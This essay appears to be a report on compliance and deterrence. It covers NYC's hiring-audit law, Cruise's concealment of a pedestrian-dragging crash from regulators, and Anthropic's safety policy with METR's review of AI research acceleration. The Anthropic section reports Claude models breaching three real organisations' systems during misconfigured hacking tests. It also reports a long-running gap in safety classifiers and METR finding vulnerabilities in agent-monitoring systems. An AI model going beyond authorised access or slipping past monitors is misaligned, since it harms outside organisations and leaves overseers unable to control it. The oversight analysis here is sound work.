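In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers to find out how many employers were publishing audits. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, and those employers' pages on two job sites, for up to half an hour each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything they might have missed.

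| | Employers searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

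A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, so the table doesn't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. The researchers acknowledge this and list seven possible reasons why an employer posted no audit. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld an audit with a bad result. Or it may have complied in a way the students couldn't see, by sending candidates the notice privately or posting the documents somewhere obscure. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

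The reply is correct, and it means nobody can confidently estimate the number of violations. But it is an awkward defence of a law meant to let the public see how employers use these tools. If nobody can tell an employer that has no tool from one that is hiding an audit, the law's supporters can't show that it is working either.

There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' impressions aren't neutral, because they sell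 these audits and might gain from stricter enforcement. But employers do have good reason not to publish a bad result, since it could help a rejected candidate sue.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law, and New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. In a sample of 32 companies, the city had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*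 (2026). Those 17 cases are uncertain because the Comptroller's staff also had trouble telling who was covered.

The city relied on complaints to find violations but received only two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post. According to the same post, the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, and only three reached the right place. Even if every call reached the right place, a candidate would be unlikely to complain about a tool she didn't know an employer had used.

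The law does little to deter an employer who weighs the savings from breaking it against the expected losses. Fines run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, or at most 547,500 dollars a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of being caught were one in 17, even the maximum fine would mean an expected loss of only about 32,000 dollars. The real chance is probably lower, because the city examined few employers. An employer with a bad audit may well expect a discrimination lawsuit to cost more than the expected fine.

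### Changes in 2026

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits, reports that the city promised to adopt most of them. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers that they might face stricter enforcement. Neither development is yet evidence that more employers commission audits or that the tools treat candidates more fairly.

In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts this with President Trump's April 2025 instruction that the federal government give such claims low priority. Because a candidate can sue under state law, an employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.70 now has a stronger reason to fix its tool, but also more to lose by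 publishing the number.

Other states have focused more on whether the use of AI leads to discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating and has treated this as a civil rights violation, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Employers must also tell employees that they use AI. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI* lists other laws on automated employment decisions, including one in Connecticut that took effect on 1 October 2026 and ones in Colorado and California that will take effect in 2027. It is too early to know whether employers will obey these laws any better than New York's.

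### Why the uninvited audit did more

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products, ran the tests and published the bad results without giving the companies a say in whether to take part. Under Local Law 144, an employer decides whether the law covers it, picks the auditor and posts the report on its own website, where it can be very hard to find. An employer with something to hide can use any of these steps to avoid scrutiny.

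The two audits also put pressure on different companies. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had built the software, so they could repair it, and one repair reached every customer. An employer in New York can complain to its vendor or stop using the tool, but usually can't change the tool itself. The vendor might act if enough customers complained, but many of them would first need to have an audit.

Comparison with competitors probably helped too, because the face-analysis companies had taken the same test and newspaper readers could see which had done worst. But hiring audits use data from different employers, and the city doesn't collect the audits in one place. A vendor whose tool does badly in one audit can say that the employer's applicants were unusual.

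This doesn't mean that uninvited audits generally work better than compulsory ones. *Gender Shades* is famous partly because companies responded to it, and audits that companies ignored attract less attention. It covered three products, while New York's law was meant to reach thousands of employers. Success was also measured differently, by error rates for *Gender Shades* and by posted documents for the law. Outsiders would also struggle to use the same method on hiring software. They can send a thousand photographs to a face-analysis product, but to test an employer's private system they would need realistic applications and a way to learn how the tool scored them.

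The New York law may have had effects that don't appear in a count of audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need the tools at all. If the tools are biased, using them less means that fewer interview decisions will depend on biased scores. But the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

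Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns candidates' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also have employers send reports in a standard format to a central collection, and they suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio. The change of scope seems the most important, because the other two wouldn't affect an employer that has already declared itself exempt. Legislators can define the scope of audit duties more easily for frontier developers, because they can use a measure such as the computing power used to train a model, which leaves a developer less room to argue that the duty doesn't apply.

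## Cruise and the regulators of driverless cars

A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, so it can't decide for itself whether the rules cover it, as New York employers often can with the city's audit law. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. More than a hundred employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, but nobody mentioned it when Cruise briefed the state regulator a few hours later.

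### Permits, crash reports and recalls

Cruise answered to two state regulators and a federal one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test driverless cars and to deploy them to the public. It can suspend a permit immediately if it sees an unreasonable risk to public safety. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers. The two agencies' roles overlap, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out. The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting robotaxi companies expand.

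The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies on crash reports and recalls rather than licensing robotaxi services. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes that cause injury or property damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In 2023, the first report was due within a day and had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, with updates due after 10 and 30 days. If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a deeper engineering analysis and a recall. For a driverless car, a recall often means a software update.

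California had its own crash report, which included a description of events, but Cruise concluded that the report applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. The car in this crash was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise didn't file one. The DMV therefore depended heavily on what Cruise chose to tell it in meetings.

### What the car did

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds, mostly from an analysis that Cruise had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent:

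1. The woman took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. The car accelerated the whole time, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived.
2. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but it didn't treat a collision between them as a possibility. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, and its driver later fled.
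3. The software began to lose track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Braking at that instant would have avoided contact, but the car sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.
4. A front wheel ran over her and the car stopped. She had been too close to the car for some of its sensors to see her properly, so the software classified the crash as a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to pull over.
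5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour before the software registered a slipping wheel and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. The car behaved as designed, but the design didn't properly handle a person trapped underneath. The woman survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for a remote operator to confirm before moving, or had carried a safety driver.

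### What staff knew and what they told regulators

The day after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the resulting report with the CPUC and made it public (Cruise, 2024).

Some of the evidence was available within minutes. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and saw skin on the road two or three car lengths behind the car. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished uploading all the car's other data. Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in an online "war room" with 77 employees. The crisis team discussed the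 dragging at 6:00, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

The leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage, which blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and showed them a video that ended at impact.

With regulators, Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The table shows how this worked out on 3 October.

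| Briefing | What officials saw | What Cruise told them about the dragging | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept cutting out and never showed the dragging clearly | Nothing | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, but the DMV says it ended at the first stop | Nothing | 13 October |
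| CPUC, by telephone, about 12:30 p.m. | No video: Cruise's employee says he offered it, but the CPUC's analyst says he didn't | Nothing | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when officials asked | Shown at the briefing |

Cruise had drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about the dragging, and notes from a meeting before the NHTSA briefing show that a deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the biggest issue. But the video failed, so NHTSA didn't know to ask about it. The same lawyer then joined the DMV briefing, where the talking points left out the movement. One employee told Quinn Emanuel about hearing that a colleague at the DMV briefing had said afterwards that they had "dodged a bullet".

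Cruise had reason to want a quiet meeting because the DMV's director was visiting its offices that day to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco. The visit had been arranged before the crash.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It ordered the suspension on the grounds that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed the disclosure claim that day, insisting that it had shared the full video.

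### Who decided, and which checks failed

The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, insisted on approving every video and statement for the media, but no one at Cruise was responsible for making sure that regulators were told the truth. Different employees attended different briefings, and some saw the full video for the first time alongside the officials they were briefing. The chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting and said he left still unaware of the dragging.

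Cruise had procedures for a serious crash. It had an incident playbook, but one interviewee said that staff abandoned it because it involved too much manual work. It also had a crisis team, which its leaders disbanded less than a day after the crash. Some employees suggested that a smaller group keep meeting, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set up the group.

Cruise also had its written reports to NHTSA checked. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first one and sent it to two lawyers and the communications director. Both lawyers knew that the car had moved again. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching" with "deflecting" in the account of how the Nissan threw the woman into the car's path, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report without it at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video that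 showed the dragging.

For the 10-day update, the paralegal needed approval only if he decided to change something. He asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash and how the pedestrian was doing. One answered no, meaning only that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. He checked the incident database, saw nothing new and reported that there were no updates. A check triggered only by a proposed change can't catch something that everyone has left out. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

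The engineers, who were the first line in the three lines model, found the problem and reported it within about six hours. The second line, made up of lawyers and government-affairs staff, failed to pass it on. They should have insisted on disclosure, but they were also busy defending the company and its plans to expand.

Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and finds that the evidence doesn't establish an intention to mislead. The firm argues that Cruise would be unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials if it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is a good argument against a planned cover-up, but a less convincing explanation of why people who knew about the dragging attended briefings without mentioning it.

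The firm's investigation also had limits. The firm didn't interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes admit things in a settlement that prosecutors might have struggled to prove at trial, so the admission doesn't establish what any individual intended. But it is a reason for caution when a firm hired by a company clears that company of bad intent. Prosecutors did credit Cruise for carrying out the internal investigation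 and publishing its findings.

### The fines and the lost permits

| Date | Consequence | Penalty in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits | None |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of all 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision | None |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24 per cent of its workforce | None |
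| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a settlement, after Cruise had first offered 75,000 | 112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a consent order over incomplete crash reports | 1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise settles the criminal charge under a three-year agreement | 500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding the robotaxi business | None |

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. Cruise stopped driverless service in its other cities within days, and Vogt resigned in November. Under the federal settlements, Cruise also had to meet with NHTSA every quarter for at least two years, as Motor Authority reports, and the criminal agreement required a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors.

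NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested, according to SFist (2024). This resembled a back-check in Gujarat, except that Cruise supplied the evidence. The reporting problem extended beyond this crash. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four that needed more detail about what the driving system had done.

The three penalties add up to about 2.1 million dollars. GM lost 732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, as The Robot Report notes, or roughly 8 million a day, so the penalties equal about six hours of losses. The permits were worth far more. GM's chief executive had recently said that Cruise could bring in 50 billion dollars a year by 2030, and without permits Cruise couldn't run a driverless taxi in its home city. The suspension also came sooner, 22 days after the crash, while the federal penalties took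 about a year.

Withholding information about the crash was not the only cause of Cruise's collapse. Cruise was losing money long before the crash, and when GM withdrew, it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. The DMV had also asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier collision with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs. Since one of the two grounds for the suspension was the car's behaviour, Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had disclosed everything on the first morning.

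Even so, by the condition for deterrence set out earlier, silence was a very bad bet. The saving, S, was perhaps a few days of better headlines and easier talks about expansion, while the loss, L, could be the entire business. The probability of detection, p, was close to 1 once Cruise had sent NHTSA the video. A company that had worked this out would have disclosed the dragging immediately.

Apparently nobody at Cruise weighed the risk that regulators would close down the business. People were reacting to news stories in the middle of the night, and each group could assume that another had told the regulators. The power to close down a business is a strong deterrent only if the people making decisions have it in mind. A larger fine probably wouldn't have helped. Quinn Emanuel's recommendation that a senior engineer or safety chief and a regulatory lawyer both approve every crash report is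 more promising. It gives two named people a reason to ask what is missing, although they could also end up signing reports without reading them.

### Waymo and the question of deterrence

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was Cruise's main competitor. In May 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after 22 reports of Waymo cars colliding with objects or apparently breaking traffic rules. Some had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles that a competent driver would have seen and avoided. Waymo changed its software to help its cars detect gates, chains and similar barriers, and had updated its whole fleet by the end of the year. In May 2025 it filed a recall covering 1,212 cars. It had counted 16 collisions with such barriers, none of which had injured anyone. NHTSA closed the evaluation that July.

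Waymo kept its permits throughout, and the recall was mostly a formal record of a repair it had already made. If regulators are this mild with companies that report a defect and fix it, and severe with companies that leave out the worst part, then companies are better off being honest. But the two cases aren't a fair test of that, because hitting a gate is much less serious than dragging a person.

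Cooperating with a recall doesn't guarantee that the repair works either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. In Austin, Texas, the school district's bus cameras had continued to record violations after Waymo updated the software. Without them, the public would have had to rely much more on Waymo's word that it had fixed the problem.

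There is little evidence that Cruise's punishment made other operators more honest. Waymo had been publishing data about its crashes before October 2023, so its later openness may have had nothing to do with Cruise. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting crashes months late under the same federal order. Those crashes involved driver-assistance systems rather than robotaxis, and Tesla blamed a fault in how it collected the data. The late reports show that Cruise's punishment failed to deter Tesla only if that explanation is wrong, because punishing another company would not have prevented a mistake.

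Shimshack and Ward could detect the effect of a fine on other polluters because they had data on many plants. So few companies run robotaxis that a similar comparison would be close to guesswork. The Cruise case does show that a regulator can stop a company it no longer trusts, at least where the company needs a permit. Developers of frontier models do not need one.

NHTSA could still learn something about deterrence by choosing past crashes at random, requesting the videos and comparing them with the companies' written reports. If companies left less out of their reports after October 2023, that would be some evidence that other operators had taken notice of Cruise's case. The checks would also warn operators that NHTSA might compare their future reports with video.

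## Anthropic's safety policy and the outside review of it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works mostly under safety rules that it wrote itself and can rewrite. No regulator can withdraw its permission to build AI models the way California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless taxis. Anthropic first published its rules in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy and had revised them eight times by July 2026. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Since 2025, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has reviewed parts of Anthropic's safety work. In November 2026, METR published evidence that Anthropic may have crossed one of its thresholds.

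### How the policy works

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and lists four AI abilities that would call for stronger protection. The first is giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only basic technical training. The second is replacing the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon of this kind. The third is committing sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, where people rely heavily on the AI system and give it wide access. The fourth is automating or dramatically speeding up research, especially AI research.

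Anthropic would consider the fourth threshold crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", has several conditions:

1. AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, or the company expects them to. It compares the new rate both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
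2. Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not double the rate, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

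Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, its staff describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, then give their reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. They must also report noteworthy departures from the practices described in the last report. The reports cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. If the company finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

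The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development goes ahead. They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors, only after that. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors already create, but not otherwise.

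Suppose an engineer finds that colleagues are using a powerful new model without the assessment the policy requires. She can report this, anonymously if she likes, to the scaling officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to him. If her complaint is about the officer, she can go to a member of the board. The company must investigate, correct the problem if she is right, and protect her from retaliation. The board receives a summary of all such reports every quarter and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Under the policy, Anthropic "may" announce such a breach publicly but doesn't have to.

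An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* named the scaling officer as the recipient of anonymous reports. The additional recipients are an improvement, because the officer approves the decisions that staff are most likely to complain about. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out and proposes changes to it. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is an Anthropic co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In the three lines model, he would belong to the second line, which is still part of management.

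### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, which includes four lapses that it disclosed in October 2024, after the first year:

- Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy specified without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to.
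- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- In one area, staff hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay but harder to check for the third lapse, because an evaluation's results don't show whether it underestimated the model. The company began to track missing techniques, but it resolved two of the other lapses partly by relaxing the rules, extending the interval between evaluations to six months and replacing the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

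Staff took much longer to notice two later problems. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk but still called the risk low.

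The other problem arose during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations because Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. The tests dated back to April, but the company missed the breaches at first and disclosed them on 30 July. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is also investigating this year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, separately from its work on research speed.

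Anyone can spot a late evaluation by checking the date, but a filter that misses part of the traffic looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong. A compliance officer who checks only that the filter exists would mark it as present for all eleven months. To find the gap, she would have to test whether it works everywhere it is supposed to.

Nothing so far suggests that anyone at Anthropic chose to leave the classifier gap open or to let the models attack real organisations, so these look like mistakes rather than neglect. Publishing them also counts in the company's favour. But a record made up mostly of a company's own disclosures can't show how many lapses the company missed or decided not to mention.

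### The rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in its new policy, which separately lists what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low and what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

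Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its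 own measures are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful they are. That seems the most likely situation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in. It is still free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so, but a compliance officer can't check whether it has considered a pause strongly enough.

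Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, although they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a pledge the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

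Both points are reasonable. An unconditional pledge is hardest to keep when a competitor is about to launch, so Anthropic might well have broken it. But people outside the company could at least have seen that it was broken. Under the new policy, they would first have to settle how far ahead Anthropic was and how careful its competitors were before they could tell whether it had broken its commitment.

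### What monitoring can do when the rule can change

The February rewrite was the largest revision, but smaller ones also affected what the checks could find.

| Date | Change | Effect on the rule or the check |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Scheduled evaluations may be six months apart instead of three | Looser |
| February 2026 | The unconditional pledge on safeguards ends and Risk Reports begin | Looser on conduct, stricter on disclosure |
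| April 2026 | The trust may request an outside review and must approve the reviewer | Stricter |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research excludes cases where AI only keeps overall progress steady | Narrower |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees must see the unredacted Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| July 2026 | The company must disclose that it has removed material from a public Risk Report | Stricter |

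Compliance staff check a company's conduct against the rule in force at the time. If Anthropic had trained a model without adequate safeguards in January 2026, they would have had a breach to report, but they might not have had one if it had done so in March. The choice to skip a safeguard and the danger to the public would have been the same in both months. A company can therefore neglect safety while fully complying with its own policy.

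The monitoring still constrains most of the people who work there. An engineer or a product manager can't amend the policy, so for them it works like any other company rule. It also makes it harder for executives to launch something the policy forbids. They have to either break the rule, and risk an employee reporting them, or change it publicly. The chief executive and the scaling officer can propose a change, but the board must approve it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

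Whether that deters them depends on how much they would lose by making a change publicly. In the formula for deterrence, publication raises the probability of detection, p, almost to 1, but the loss, L, may still be small if the only consequence is a few critical articles. L would rise only if customers, investors or legislators responded, and Anthropic did not need any regulator's approval to make the February change.

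### Internal auditors and compliance reviewers

In the policy, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries the policy out, but it doesn't say who does them or give the reviewers a direct line to the board, which an internal audit unit would have. In his 2023 proposal for such a unit at frontier developers, Schuett argued that it could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Gomez and colleagues addressed practical questions in their December 2025 proposal, including how often auditors should examine a developer, how much sensitive information they need, and whether the developer should use its own staff, hire an outside firm, or combine the two.

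Internal auditors would have been well placed to look for the classifier gap. They could also examine a proposed rule change before the board votes on it. Even if the scaling officer who proposes a weaker rule is sincere, directors would learn more if someone who doesn't work for the chief executive told them what the old rule had prevented. The directors could still approve the change, and the public might never see the auditors' advice.

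In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues proposed that an independent party check whether a developer is following its own framework. They expect this to improve compliance and give outsiders more reason to trust the developer, but warn that it could leak sensitive information, add costs and damage the developer's reputation. They describe options ranging from a minimal review to a comprehensive one.

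Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time, that the right people approved it and that the board received a copy. The policy limits the review to procedure, so the reviewer wouldn't judge whether the report's conclusions were correct.

Outsiders also have to judge the reasoning, because a company can complete every step and still reach a poor conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion, a problem that a review of procedure would probably have missed. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample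 size and how the company framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could already speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

### How METR measured the speed of research

METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's work since October 2025. In March 2026, it reported on a pilot in which one of its employees tested some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

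METR's largest study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), carried out between 12 August and 29 October. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

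Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, records of how efficient its training had become, and internal surveys and analyses. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also interviewed about 15 staff members and met often with two of the company's researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information because it was too sensitive. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

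This is close to the second of the four assurance levels described earlier, so METR could have noticed cherry-picked results but would have struggled to detect forged data.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number grew before and after October 2025. As a hypothetical example, if the index rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points in the year after, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The table combines METR's main findings with details that Lorica and The Indian Express took from its report.

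| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement: current pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising |
| Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
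| Share of the current acceleration due to AI, a tentative estimate | About 80% |
| Productivity that staff reported with the best internal model, compared with working without AI | About 12 times |

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Its team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most of the project staff came to accept the estimate of about 2 times, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

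The 12-fold productivity figure is far larger than a doubling, but it is much weaker evidence. It comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, in which people estimated how much they would have done without AI. METR had itself warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even if the estimates were right, a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait as long for an experiment to finish.

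The estimate of about 2 times has weaknesses. The index consists largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it may not reflect progress on messier work. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. This may partly explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. If so, an average over the past year would be too low.

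Outsiders couldn't have done this study with public information. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos model. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend.

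### What Anthropic removed

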